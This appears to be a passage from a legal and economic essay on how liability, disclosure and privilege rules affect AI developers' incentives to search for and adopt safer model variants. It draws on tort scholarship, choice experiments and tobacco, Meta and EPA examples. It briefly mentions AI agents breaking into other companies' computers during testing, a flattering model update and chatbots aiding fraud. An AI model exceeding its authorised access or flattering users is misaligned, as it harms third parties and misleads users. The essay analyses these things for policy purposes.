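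These rules would help the family with the log entry for B only if the entry exists. The disclosure duty covers evidence that the company has, so a developer that never wrote an entry has nothing to withhold. The model bill handles that situation better because it requires developers to keep the records. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one is on the market. A developer would surely argue that the same principle protects it here, even though B was never on the market. The family would need to show that A was less safe than people could expect, and could then use B as evidence that avoiding the danger was practical.

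### Negligence or product liability

People suing AI developers can claim both product liability and negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. The complaint in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for example, includes negligence, strict liability for a design defect and failure to warn. But scholars disagree about which should be the main basis for liability, and a legislature writing a duty about set-aside alternatives would have to decide.

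Sharkey prefers product liability because it focuses on the product instead of the developer's "often-opaque practices". She also argues that product liability has adapted to new technology before. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a New York court let a driver sue the maker of a car he had bought from a dealer, and courts later developed strict liability as mass production spread. She thinks the law should place responsibility on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The developer is usually in that position when a language model has a flaw, but a business that fine-tunes the model for its own customers may be better placed to fix a flaw it introduced.

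*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, defends negligence as the main basis for liability. Compared with product liability, negligence is more flexible, which suits models that people use for almost everything, and it takes more account of benefits to people other than the user. Ramakrishnan also sees gaps in product liability, including models that a developer uses only internally. A possible example is Iowa's separate claim, in the suits of October 2026, over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the developer may well have been careless even if it has not sold or released any product.

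Negligence has an advantage for set-aside alternatives because it lets a court examine the decision itself, including who rejected B, what they knew and whether their reason was a good one. It also covers rejected safeguards that aren't features of a model, such as closer monitoring or a later release. Sharkey's argument about opaque practices is weaker where the injured person must prove a reasonable alternative design, because that person then needs the developer's files anyway. It is much stronger under *Barker*, where the developer must justify its design.

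Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by borrowing a rule from product liability. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a deliberate wrong or crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate safety expectations, the injured person could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help someone whose AI agent emptied their bank account. It would help less with variant B, because a reply can be harmful without being an obvious malfunction. The dispute would be about whether a lower rate of such replies was worth the extra refusals. A better rule for that dispute would combine negligence with *Barker*'s burden of proof. Once the injured person showed that the developer had tested a safer variant, the developer would have to prove it had a good reason to reject that variant.

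The two scholars also differ on how lawsuits affect information about risk. Sharkey expects lawsuits to reveal it, as they have with drugs whose dangers emerged only after approval. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing them. Both effects are plausible, since lawsuits can expose a company's internal records, and employees who fear a lawsuit are careful about what they write down.

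## Why a duty can discourage the search

Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating risks, but whether it does depends on what they would be liable for. If the law penalises only refusing to adopt a safer variant, a developer may find it easiest to protect itself by not looking for one, since it can't refuse a variant it never found.

### A search that benefits everyone except the developer

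Suppose a search costs a developer $1 million and has a 50% chance of finding a safer variant. Adopting that variant would cost $6 million and prevent $10 million of harm to other people. The search is worth making because, on average, it costs $4 million ($1 million plus half of $6 million) and prevents $5 million of harm.

The developer's own costs depend on the liability rule:

| Developer's average cost, in $ million | No liability | It pays only for alternatives it found and refused | It also pays for harm a reasonable search would have avoided |
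|---|---|---|---|
| If it doesn't search | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| If it searches | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| What it does | Doesn't search | Doesn't search | Searches, and adopts what it finds |

The rule in the middle column gives a developer that has already found the variant a reason to adopt it, since adopting it for $6 million is cheaper than paying for $10 million of harm. But because finding the variant means facing one of those costs, the developer would prefer not to find it, and the public ends up no safer than with no liability.

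The middle rule can even reduce what people know. Suppose the search also brings the developer $2 million in other benefits, such as finding faults that annoy customers. With no liability, the developer would search, because the benefits exceed the $1 million cost. Under the middle rule, searching costs it $4 million on average, so it doesn't search. Without liability it might have shelved the safer variant, but under the middle rule nobody learns that the variant was possible.

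The rule in the last column gives the developer the right incentive only if courts apply it accurately. If they recognise three in four of the cases where a search would have found something, not searching costs $3.75 million on average, and the developer is again better off not searching. Courts would have to recognise more than 80% of these cases, which would be difficult because they would have to decide what a search that nobody made would have found.

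Courts can also mistakenly penalize a developer for reasonably rejecting a safer alternative. Suppose a developer finds a variant that would cost $15 million to adopt and prevent $10 million of harm. Refusing it is reasonable, but jurors may be angry that the company compared injuries with costs, as Ford learned in the Pinto case. If they have a one-in-four chance of awarding $40 million, merely finding the variant costs the developer $10 million on average.

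### Which rule the law resembles

On paper, US design law is closer to the rule in the last column, because an injured person can propose an alternative that the maker never tested. But many courts don't treat a failure to test as a wrong in itself. Bexis (2010), a product liability blogger, listed decisions that rejected a separate duty to test, including a 1972 Iowa case about a rope sling. The list deliberately excludes decisions that went the other way, so it can't show how common this view is. In courts that take this view, the injured person still has to prove one of the three usual kinds of defect. For an AI model, they might have to find the alternative that the developer chose not to look for.

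Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found a similar problem with chemicals. People who sue over cancer that developed decades after exposure must produce research linking it to the product. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but the results could be used against it. Wagner argued that a manufacturer would rationally choose ignorance, because it faced almost no penalty for failing to research its product's risks, while what it learned could expose it to ruinous liability. Even an excellent testing programme gave it no reliable protection from lawsuits. More than 80% of the chemicals then on sale had no toxicity research.

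That figure doesn't prove liability caused the gap. Testing costs money and rarely helps sell a chemical, so many companies would have skipped it anyway, and Wagner also blamed market and regulatory failures. The argument is weaker for harms that appear at once or have a distinctive cause. A chatbot's instructions for a fraud may survive in a chat log, which makes them easier to trace than a carcinogen. A slow effect on someone's mental health is harder to trace, like the cancers Wagner discussed.

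Wagner also distinguished questions that science can't answer from those a company could answer by testing. Nobody can establish what a particular user would have done without a chatbot, but a developer can measure how often the chatbot endorses delusions. Wagner objected that courts made injured people supply both kinds of evidence, when manufacturers should have been responsible for the basic testing.

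### What the economic models find

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a company that doesn't know how dangerous its activity is but can find out before deciding how careful to be. Suppose it spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident would cause damage d. The total expected cost is

x + p(x) × d

A company that doesn't know how dangerous its activity is (d) has to choose its level of care for the average case. It spends too much on care if the activity is fairly safe and too little if it is dangerous. If the company learns d, it can match its care to the actual danger.

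Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise Shavell's results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Under strict liability, a company investigates and takes care to the right degree, because it pays for both the harm and the precautions and so receives the full benefit of knowing more. Under negligence, the result depends on whether the court judges only the company's care or also its decision to stay uninformed. The last two columns of the search example differ in the same way.

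These results assume that the company cares only about average costs and has no insurance. A negligence rule can also make companies investigate too much. Kaplow and Shavell argued in a related paper that a company escapes liability entirely by meeting the legal standard, so information that helps it do so can be worth more to the company than to society.

Disclosure rules can also discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will choose not to test only if the law requires it to disclose its results. Their model assumes that testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result, so sellers test and publish. If disclosure is compulsory, buyers believe that a silent seller hasn't tested, and they treat its product as average.

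*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each sell a different product and can pay to learn how much harm it does. Buyers know the range of possible harm but can't tell whether a firm has tested. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a product costs nothing to make, and ten buyers value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10. It does each user either $2 or $6 of harm, with equal probability.

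| What buyers believe | Most profitable price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is $2 | $4 | 4 | $16 |
| The harm is $6 | $2 | 2 | $4 |
| The harm is $4 on average | $3 | 3 | $9 |

If the firm must publish its result, testing raises its average profit from $9 to $10, so it won't pay $1.20 for a test. If it can hide a bad result and buyers assume that a silent firm has no result, testing raises its average profit to $12.50, so the test is worth buying.

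When disclosure is voluntary, buyers come to distrust firms that don't report test results. This strengthens the incentive to test, because a firm that hasn't tested looks as bad as one that is hiding a bad result. In this example, every firm ends up testing, and buyers correctly infer that a silent firm got a bad result. Voluntary disclosure therefore produces more information than compulsory disclosure, and firms and buyers together gain $1.50 per product, which is more than the cost of the test.

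Voluntary disclosure doesn't always work so well. In the full model, testing costs some firms more than others, so some silent firms really are ignorant, and firms with bad results can hide among them. Buyers then underestimate the danger of some products and overestimate the danger of others. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. The same is true under negligence, because firms in the model take the required care and never have to pay damages. Under strict liability, the choice makes no difference, because buyers know they will receive full compensation and don't need to know the risk.

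The case for voluntary disclosure relies on buyers avoiding products that might harm them, so it is weaker for AI. Someone who loses their savings to a fraud planned with a chatbot may never have used the chatbot, and the fraudster won't switch to a safer one. Full compensation is also unrealistic when the victim dies.

Polinsky and Shavell add that mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator could similarly require a test for flattery and miss a fault nobody had thought of.

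The incentive to avoid information can continue after release. Ben-Shahar modelled a manufacturer that learns about a product's dangers while people are using it. In this analysis, product liability law weakened the manufacturer's incentive to learn more, and harsher liability after a recall made the manufacturer more likely to leave the product on the market too long. An AI developer can replace a model much more cheaply than a car maker can recall cars, but withdrawing a model may still look like an admission that it was dangerous.

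### Experiments on chosen ignorance

People sometimes avoid information even when no court is involved. Kuang, Dana and Weber tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) with a version of the dictator game, in which one participant decides how much money both will get. The person deciding could take $6 and leave the other $1, or choose $5 each. When both payoffs were visible, 74% chose the equal split. Spiekermann describes the design and results in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013).

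In another version, the payoffs to the other person were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case taking $6 would also give the other person $5. Participants could find out which by clicking a button for free. Even so, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found the original payoffs, only 25% took the $6.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, later combined 56 results from experiments of this type, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided information about how their choice affected others when they had the option. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when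 they received it automatically.

Vu and colleagues found evidence that people wanted an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. In July 2026, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler argued in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* that it was premature to conclude that selfishness was the main motive. Once someone has decided not to look, taking more money is the only sensible choice, whatever their reason for not looking.

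Their experiment varied what was at stake. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% left the charity's payoff hidden. When they divided it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4% still left a payoff hidden. When the charities' interests did not conflict either, 13.5% did. In the self-or-charity version, about 41% of the decisions not to look came from people who looked in both other versions, which suggests a selfish motive. But a third came from people who looked in none of them and may not have been paying attention.

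These motives call for different responses. A developer avoiding bad news may search if it would be liable for not searching, while one that hasn't thought about flattery may only need a checklist. Spiekermann points out that some people may also believe they have to be fair only when they know their choice would hurt someone. A law that penalised only known alternatives would encourage that belief.

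The experiments involved individuals and small sums, so they can't predict how often a company will decline to run a safety test. Companies have budgets, lawyers and staff whose job is to find problems. But groups can also make it easier to stay ignorant. Spiekermann argues that people keep biased beliefs more easily when everyone around them shares those beliefs.

### Liggett's cigarette and Meta's research

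The American tobacco company Liggett developed a cigarette called XA, whose tobacco contained palladium and magnesium nitrate. Tar from its smoke caused far fewer tumours when researchers painted it on the skin of mice. Liggett never sold it in the United States. James Mold, a senior scientist on the project, testified in a smoker's lawsuit in 1988 that the company's lawyers feared the safer cigarette would amount to an admission that its other cigarettes were dangerous.

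Mold's testimony describes a cost that the search example left out, though it doesn't establish that XA would have saved lives, since mouse skin is a poor substitute for human lungs. If adopting a safer variant also brought $5 million in claims over the old one, adoption would cost $11 million instead of $6 million. That is more than the $10 million of harm it would prevent, so the developer would shelve the variant even if it had to pay for all the harm. Liggett had already searched, but a company that expected this outcome would have little reason to start searching.

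More recent allegations concern Meta, which owns Facebook. Court filings unsealed in November 2025, in lawsuits by US school districts, described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then ended the research and kept the findings to itself. Meta replied that it had stopped because the method was flawed, and that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they left it. That is a real weakness, because participants knew they had stopped and could expect to feel better, but it would also have been a reason to design a better study.

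In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited or blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the company tightened its control over research after an employee leaked internal studies in 2021. Meta said the employees had chosen a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That number makes it hard to claim that Meta stopped such research altogether, but it doesn't show which questions researchers were allowed to ask. If the employees are right, the company feared leaks and bad publicity as well as lawsuits, so changing liability law would remove only some of its reasons to restrict research.

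The evidence about AI developers is less direct. Workday kept its bias tests confidential and one lender capped its bias checks, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests found. None of these cases shows a language model developer skipping a safety test for fear of liability. Such a decision would be hard to detect from outside because there would be no test results to leak or disclose.

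### When a safeguard adds liability

Liability can also discourage a developer from adopting the safeguards it finds. Strict liability arguably does this if courts treat an AI safeguard's failure as a manufacturing defect, which the Third Restatement defines as a departure from the product's intended design.

An airbag is designed to inflate under specified physical conditions. If it works as specified and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI developers often state a safeguard's purpose as an outcome, such as "filter harmful content", and a court could treat that outcome as the intended design. Every harmful reply that got past the filter would then be a malfunction, and the developer would be strictly liable even if no filter could have caught it. A developer with no filter would have promised no such outcome, so an injured person would have to prove that the AI system's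 design was unreasonable.

Suppose a filter would prevent 90 of 100 injuries. A developer that adopts it is automatically liable for the other 10, while a developer that doesn't may pay nothing for all 100 if the injured people can't prove that a filter was practical. In the search example, if adopting the safer variant added $3 million of automatic liability, searching would cost $5.5 million on average, compared with $5 million for not searching. The developer would then stop searching, even under the rule that had previously led it to search.

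One proposed solution is to judge malfunctions by the older consumer expectations test. People given an adequate warning don't expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure wouldn't automatically make the developer liable. This would remove the penalty, but it relies heavily on warnings, which a fraud victim who never used the chatbot won't have read.

The penalty may also be smaller than the argument implies. Courts could look at how the developer built the filter instead of what it hoped the filter would do. If a developer omitted a common filter, an injured person could easily bring a design claim by pointing to competitors that use it. The problem is more serious for a new safeguard that only one developer has tested, since nobody else could easily prove that it works.

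### Why developers search anyway

Developers have their own reasons to search, such as needing to know how a model behaves before they connect it to their own code and computers. In the search example, a developer facing no liability searches if its private benefits from searching exceed $1 million. Liability for refusing alternatives it finds raises that threshold to $4 million.

Customers can provide part of that benefit. A hospital or bank may refuse to buy a model without test results, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers assume that a firm that doesn't disclose results has a worse product than average. A developer can also lose users after a public failure, along with staff who don't want to work on an unsafe product. But customers don't always favour the safer model, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update.

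An insurer could also ask for safety tests and charge less when the results are good. But Bajtelsmit and Thistle showed that insurance can make a company prefer ignorance even when information is free. Suppose a developer's expected losses are either $2 million or $10 million a year, but it doesn't know which. It can insure against both possibilities for about $6 million. If it investigates first, it may learn that it has to pay $10 million. A cautious company may prefer the certain $6 million unless investigating would help it reduce its losses substantially.

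A company's incentive to investigate depends heavily on what its insurer can observe. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that, in their earlier work on negligence, companies do gain from investigating if insurers can't tell who has investigated, because the policies insurers then offer reward low-risk companies for learning their risk. Insurers usually renew policies every year and can charge more after a bad loss. That gives a developer a reason to look for faults that would soon lead to claims, but much less reason to look for faults that cause harm victims may not notice for years or may never connect with the model.

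## Rules that protect the search without excusing a refusal

Several US rules are meant to keep companies from being worse off for looking for problems. Most keep evidence out of court or reduce a penalty. The main danger is that they also help a company that found a safer option and chose not to use it, so the conditions for getting the protection matter as much as the protection itself.

### The lenders' self-test privilege

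In 1996 Congress created a privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. A privilege lets its holder withhold evidence that a court or agency could otherwise demand. The current rule, the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, covers only voluntary tests designed specifically to check a lender's compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test must also produce information that the lender could not get from its loan files. The standard example is sending a branch two fictitious applicants who differ only in race and comparing how staff treat them.

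If the results show that the lender more likely than not broke the law, the lender must take corrective action that is reasonably likely to fix the cause and the effects. It might change a policy, retrain staff and offer a loan to a real applicant it wrongly turned down. In return, agencies and applicants can't obtain the results or use them to prove a violation of the Act. They can still ask whether the lender ran a test, when, and by what method. If they prove a violation in some other way, they can use the results to set the penalty.

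A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows any part of the results to an agency, an applicant or the public, or if it uses them in its own defence. It can also lose the privilege by failing to keep the records for the required 25 months.

The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original rule, explained these conditions in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997). Congress wanted lenders to correct discrimination, and testing was only a means to that. Lenders asked for a good-faith standard, under which a correction would be enough if it reflected reasonable business judgement. The Federal Reserve refused because the lender's own judgement would then largely decide whether it kept the privilege. Some lenders also asked to be allowed to discard their records if they did not claim the privilege. The Federal Reserve refused that too, because a lender could then destroy bad results instead of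 acting on them.

The privilege has covered very little model testing, because the rule excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files and lenders normally test scoring models on past applications. If a lender runs its model on 50,000 old files, finds a gap in approval rates, and trains 100 alternatives on the same files, none of that work is privileged. Lenders objected that the rule would protect little except tests with fictitious applicants, which they seldom used for credit cards or car loans. Bank regulators replied that most large banks already reviewed their files without any protection. The Federal Reserve admitted that it was hard to know whether a broader privilege would produce more testing or only more secrecy.

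The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the April rule that ended disparate impact under the Act, changed little of the privilege's text. It deleted a phrase that had expressly barred prospective applicants from using the results, as the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine noted. The indirect effect may be larger. The privilege covers only tests of compliance with the Act or the regulation, and the regulation no longer treats disparate impact as a violation, so a test for disparate impact alone arguably no longer qualifies. The privilege also doesn't apply to suits brought only under state law, where disparate impact claims are now more important.

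An AI developer would have similar trouble with a privilege written this way. Developers use the same tests to improve a product and to check its safety, but the lenders' rule protects only the part of a test that serves compliance. The ban on sharing would be a bigger problem, because a developer that showed its results to a regulator would lose the protection. The Federal Reserve thought an exception for regulators would be useful, but the housing department, which had to issue a matching rule, believed the statute didn't allow one.

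### Repairs after an injury

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes a change that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use the change to prove negligence or a defect. The drafters' notes, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010), explain that such a change doesn't prove earlier fault, since people learn from accidents, and that companies might hesitate to make changes that could be used against them in court.

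The rule has exceptions. Its current wording, in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Evid. 407*, lets a court admit the change to challenge a witness's credibility or, if the company disputes that a precaution was feasible, to show that it was. If a developer replaced variant A with variant B after an injury and then told the jury that nothing better than A was possible, the court could admit the replacement to rebut that claim.

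Timing is the bigger limit on the rule for set-aside alternatives. According to a 1997 note by the rule's drafters, it doesn't exclude measures a company took before the injury, even if it took them after designing the product. The rule therefore doesn't exclude a developer's test of B before releasing A. It can also exclude evidence of a change in one lawsuit but not in another. If a developer switches to B on 1 August, a person injured in June can't use the switch to prove fault, but the rule doesn't stop someone injured in September by an old copy of A from using it. Many courts also admit evidence of the investigation that led to a repair, even when the rule excludes the repair itself.

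Courts disagree about whether the rule covers only repairs related to the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2022) compares two medical cases. In a 2021 case about hernia mesh, an Ohio judge required a causal link because the rule could otherwise exclude evidence of a change made ten years later. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), about a cooling device that damaged a patient's foot, the Seventh Circuit excluded evidence of a new warning label and called the maker's motive irrelevant. The second reading would favor AI developers, which update their models constantly. A developer that replaced A because B was cheaper to run could keep evidence of the switch out of court as if it had been a safety repair.

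### Legal advice and self-criticism

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended the privilege to employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions, but not to the underlying facts. An engineer may refuse to reveal what she told the lawyer about B, but she must still answer questions about what she knows of it. The ruling that protected Workday's bias-testing data suggests that this distinction is less clear when lawyers commission the tests.

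This privilege applies whether or not the developer fixes anything. It protects a developer that shelved B as much as one that adopted it, and it encourages both to have lawyers supervise their safety tests. It is therefore a poor way to encourage developers to search for safer alternatives.

Some courts have recognised a separate privilege for self-critical analysis, meaning a company's candid review of its own failings. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed patients' care. Other courts have been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews that a cruise company had conducted before an accident. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to conduct such reviews and would rarely stop because a court might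 see them. Most tests of alternatives that a developer set aside would be routine reviews of this kind, so no developer could count on the privilege.

By 2001, 25 states had a privilege of this sort in their environmental laws, which let companies withhold some documents from their own environmental audits. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reported a survey that found these laws had no effect on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed. Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed the laws, but the survey came from the state legislatures' own association. The privilege may also fail when a company needs it. In 2021, according to the law firm Adams and Reese, a federal court in Texas declined to apply the state's privilege in a Clean Air Act suit.

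### What companies told the EPA

The EPA preferred to reduce penalties. Its fines have a punitive part, based on the gravity of the violation, and a part equal to what the company gained by breaking the law. Under its 1995 audit policy, revised in 2000, the agency waives the punitive part if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. A company that meets the other conditions without systematic auditing gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm, and companies must always pay the part equal to their gains.

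By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 violations disclosed in 137 audit policy cases with those the EPA had found by its usual methods between 1994 and 1999.

| | Audit policy | Usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
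| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency proceedings, about $527,000 in court |

In one case the telephone company GTE disclosed hundreds of violations for not telling the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Fines are an imperfect measure of severity, and about half of the usual cases had no recorded fine. But the kinds of violation differ too much for missing data to explain.

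The structure of the fines may explain some of it. Suppose the punitive part is a share x of the fine F, and the company thinks the EPA has a probability p of finding the violation itself. The company pays (1 − x)F if it discloses and pF on average if it stays silent, so disclosure is cheaper when

p > 1 − x

GTE's fine was about 98% punitive, so disclosure made sense if the company thought it had more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. A factory that had saved a lot of money by not installing pollution equipment might face a fine that was only half punitive, so it would gain from disclosing only if it thought the EPA was more likely than not to find out.

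Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggested that some companies might disclose trivial violations to distract regulators from serious ones, or keep quiet about emissions because neighbours could sue over them. Their data couldn't separate these explanations or show how many companies had found a serious violation, fixed it and told nobody, which would have been good for the environment. They proposed reducing fines whenever a company's own audit had helped the EPA detect a violation, even if the company hadn't disclosed it.

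*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that the EPA had caught. It also found mostly reporting violations and more use by large companies than small ones, but no evidence that inspections increased use of the policy. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), however, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution. If they are right, a reward for disclosure works best when the regulator might find the problem anyway.

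Minor disclosures could still be a sign of better behaviour. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) found that, under the Clean Air Act, regulators then paid less attention to facilities that had disclosed, especially those with good records, and that compliance improved among the facilities that disclosed. The improvement is hard to interpret by itself, because inspectors who visit less often also find fewer violations. A later version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but only at facilities with clean past records. These companies chose to take part, so the policy may have done more to identify companies that were already careful than to make companies careful.

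An AI regulator offering similar rewards should expect developers to report many small findings, such as a filter setting that blocked slightly more spam. It shouldn't measure success by the number of reports, or reduce the penalty for a serious problem because the developer reported trivial findings.

### Rewarding and requiring a search

California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, reward bias testing without hiding the results. They make evidence of testing relevant to a claim or defence, along with the tests' quality, scope, recency and results, and the employer's response to them. A lack of testing is also relevant. Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* overstates the rules by calling bias testing an "affirmative defense", which would mean that an employer could defeat a claim by proving it had tested.

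This approach suits alternatives that were set aside because it gives credit for the response to a problem as well as the search for it. An employer that found a problem and ignored it has little to gain from showing its tests. The weakness is that nobody can predict how much credit a jury will give, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against a test that could produce unfavorable results.

A minimum search requirement removes a developer's choice not to search. A regulator could require developers to test each major release for a fixed list of harms, including flattery, and compare it with several alternatives they could realistically release, such as late checkpoints, versions with stricter filter thresholds, and the previous version. The regulator would then need to check only that the developer ran the comparisons, rather than estimate what a missing search would have found.

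Developers could satisfy such a rule by comparing near-identical variants or by choosing alternatives that were bound to lose. An outside evaluator could make this harder by choosing one of the alternatives after seeing the test log. Developers should have to complete the list at a minimum, but completing it may not be enough.

### When the records disappear

A developer that has to search for safer alternatives might delete what it finds. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, because it failed to take reasonable steps, and nothing can replace the information. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling jurors to assume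 that the lost information was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the party.

Even gross carelessness isn't enough for those severe sanctions, which protects companies from losing a case over an honest mistake in a huge computer system. The rule also leaves a large gap for alternatives that developers set aside. A developer that deletes B in a routine clean-up a month after release, before it has any reason to expect a suit, has not broken the rule. Neither has one that never recorded B's results, because the rule doesn't require anyone to create a record.

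A separate duty to keep the records would close most of this gap, especially with an adverse inference like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. The inference should depend on how important the missing record is. Losing one of 380 checkpoint scores shouldn't decide a case, but a developer that can't produce its only comparison of A and B should have to explain why.

### A combination for AI developers

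No single rule here both encourages a developer to search and leaves its refusal to adopt what it finds open to challenge, but parts of these rules can be combined. The developer would have to complete a minimum search before each major release, keep the results and give the regulator a list of the alternatives it set aside. It would not lose any protection by sharing this information with the regulator or an evaluator.

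If the developer later found a safer variant and adopted it within 60 days, people injured before the discovery could not use the test or the switch to prove fault. They could still sue with other evidence and receive full compensation. As under Rule 407, they could use the test if the developer claimed that nothing safer was feasible. The regulator would also reduce punitive fines. A developer that refused to adopt the variant would get none of these protections, and a court could see the whole record. Legal advice would stay private in every case, but test data would not count as legal advice just because a lawyer had ordered the test.

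Suppose three developers each release variant A on 20 May, and in June a fraudster uses A's instructions to steal someone's savings. The first developer never looked for anything safer. The second completed the minimum search without finding the safer variant B, then found it in July and switched in August, within the 60 days. The third found B on 14 May and released A anyway.

| Rule | Never searched | Found B and switched | Found B and refused |
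|---|---|---|---|
| A self-test privilege extended to AI | Has nothing to protect | Protects the July test | Gives no protection if the law required a fix |
| Rule 407 | Has no effect | Excludes the switch, but perhaps not the test | Has no effect |
| Attorney-client privilege | Has nothing to protect | May hide tests that lawyers ordered | May hide tests that lawyers ordered |
| EPA-style reduction | Gives nothing | Lowers punitive fines | Gives nothing |
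| Rule 37(e) | Has no effect | Has no effect if the records survive | Applies only if the developer loses records after expecting a suit |
| The combination | Imposes a fine and presumes that a safer variant existed | Excludes the test and the switch, and lowers punitive fines | Opens the full record to the court |

When a developer never searched, the presumption against it makes up for the evidence the victim lacks. The developer could rebut the presumption by letting an evaluator run the search it never ran, using the methods available in May. If that search found nothing, the developer would still owe the fine but could defend the lawsuit normally.

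Someone defrauded in late July, after the test but before the switch, could still use the test against the developer that switched, because by then it knew about B. The developer could answer that it needed a few weeks to retest B. The risk of such claims gives a developer a reason to move quickly once it has found a safer alternative.

A developer that refused to adopt the safer alternative, B, loses protection but can still win the case. The record is its best defence if the developer kept A because B would have refused 30,000 more legitimate requests per million, but it helps the victim if the developer kept A because people came back to that model more often.

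The fine for not searching, multiplied by the chance of being caught, has to exceed what a developer saves by not searching. In the earlier search example, liability for known alternatives alone made searching $4 million more expensive than not searching. If the regulator caught four in five developers that skipped the search, the fine would therefore have to exceed $5 million. A fine just above that amount would still be too small if developers feared that jurors would award $40 million over a reasonable refusal, so the combination also depends on courts judging refusals predictably.

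## Choosing between a duty to explain and a duty to adopt

Even if developers must keep good records and search for safer variants, a legislature must still decide what to require when a developer finds one and doesn't want to use it. It could require only a written entry, require a convincing reason, or make the developer release the safer variant.

### Four levels of demand

The table applies four possible demands to variants A and B from the earlier examples. B gives fewer harmful replies but refuses more legitimate requests.

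| Demand | Who decides between A and B | Evidence they need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alternative | The developer | A complete log, which an auditor can compare with the automatic test records | The developer releases A and files the entry for B |
| Explain the refusal | The developer, though a regulator can reject an unsupported explanation | The test results and assumptions behind the reason | The developer releases A if it can support its claim about refusals |
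| Adopt unless the cost is disproportionate | A regulator or court | Estimates of the harm B prevents and of what B costs the developer and its users | It depends on how much a needless refusal costs |
| Adopt whenever feasible | A regulator or court | Proof that B works and that the developer could release it | The developer releases B |

"Disproportionate" usually means more than "higher than the benefit". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English law has expected employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A rule could express this with a multiplier k, so that the developer must adopt the safer variant when

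cost of adopting it ≤ k × harm it prevents

When k is 1, this is Learned Hand's formula. In the invented figures from the discussion of product design, B prevents about $650,000 of harm a year on the retest, and its extra refusals cost $3 million at one cent each. That cost is about 4.6 times the harm prevented, so the developer could keep A if k were 3 but not if it were 5. If each refusal cost a tenth of a cent, the total would be $300,000, and the developer would have to adopt B even if k were 1. The official who sets the cost of a refusal may therefore have more influence than the legislators who choose k.

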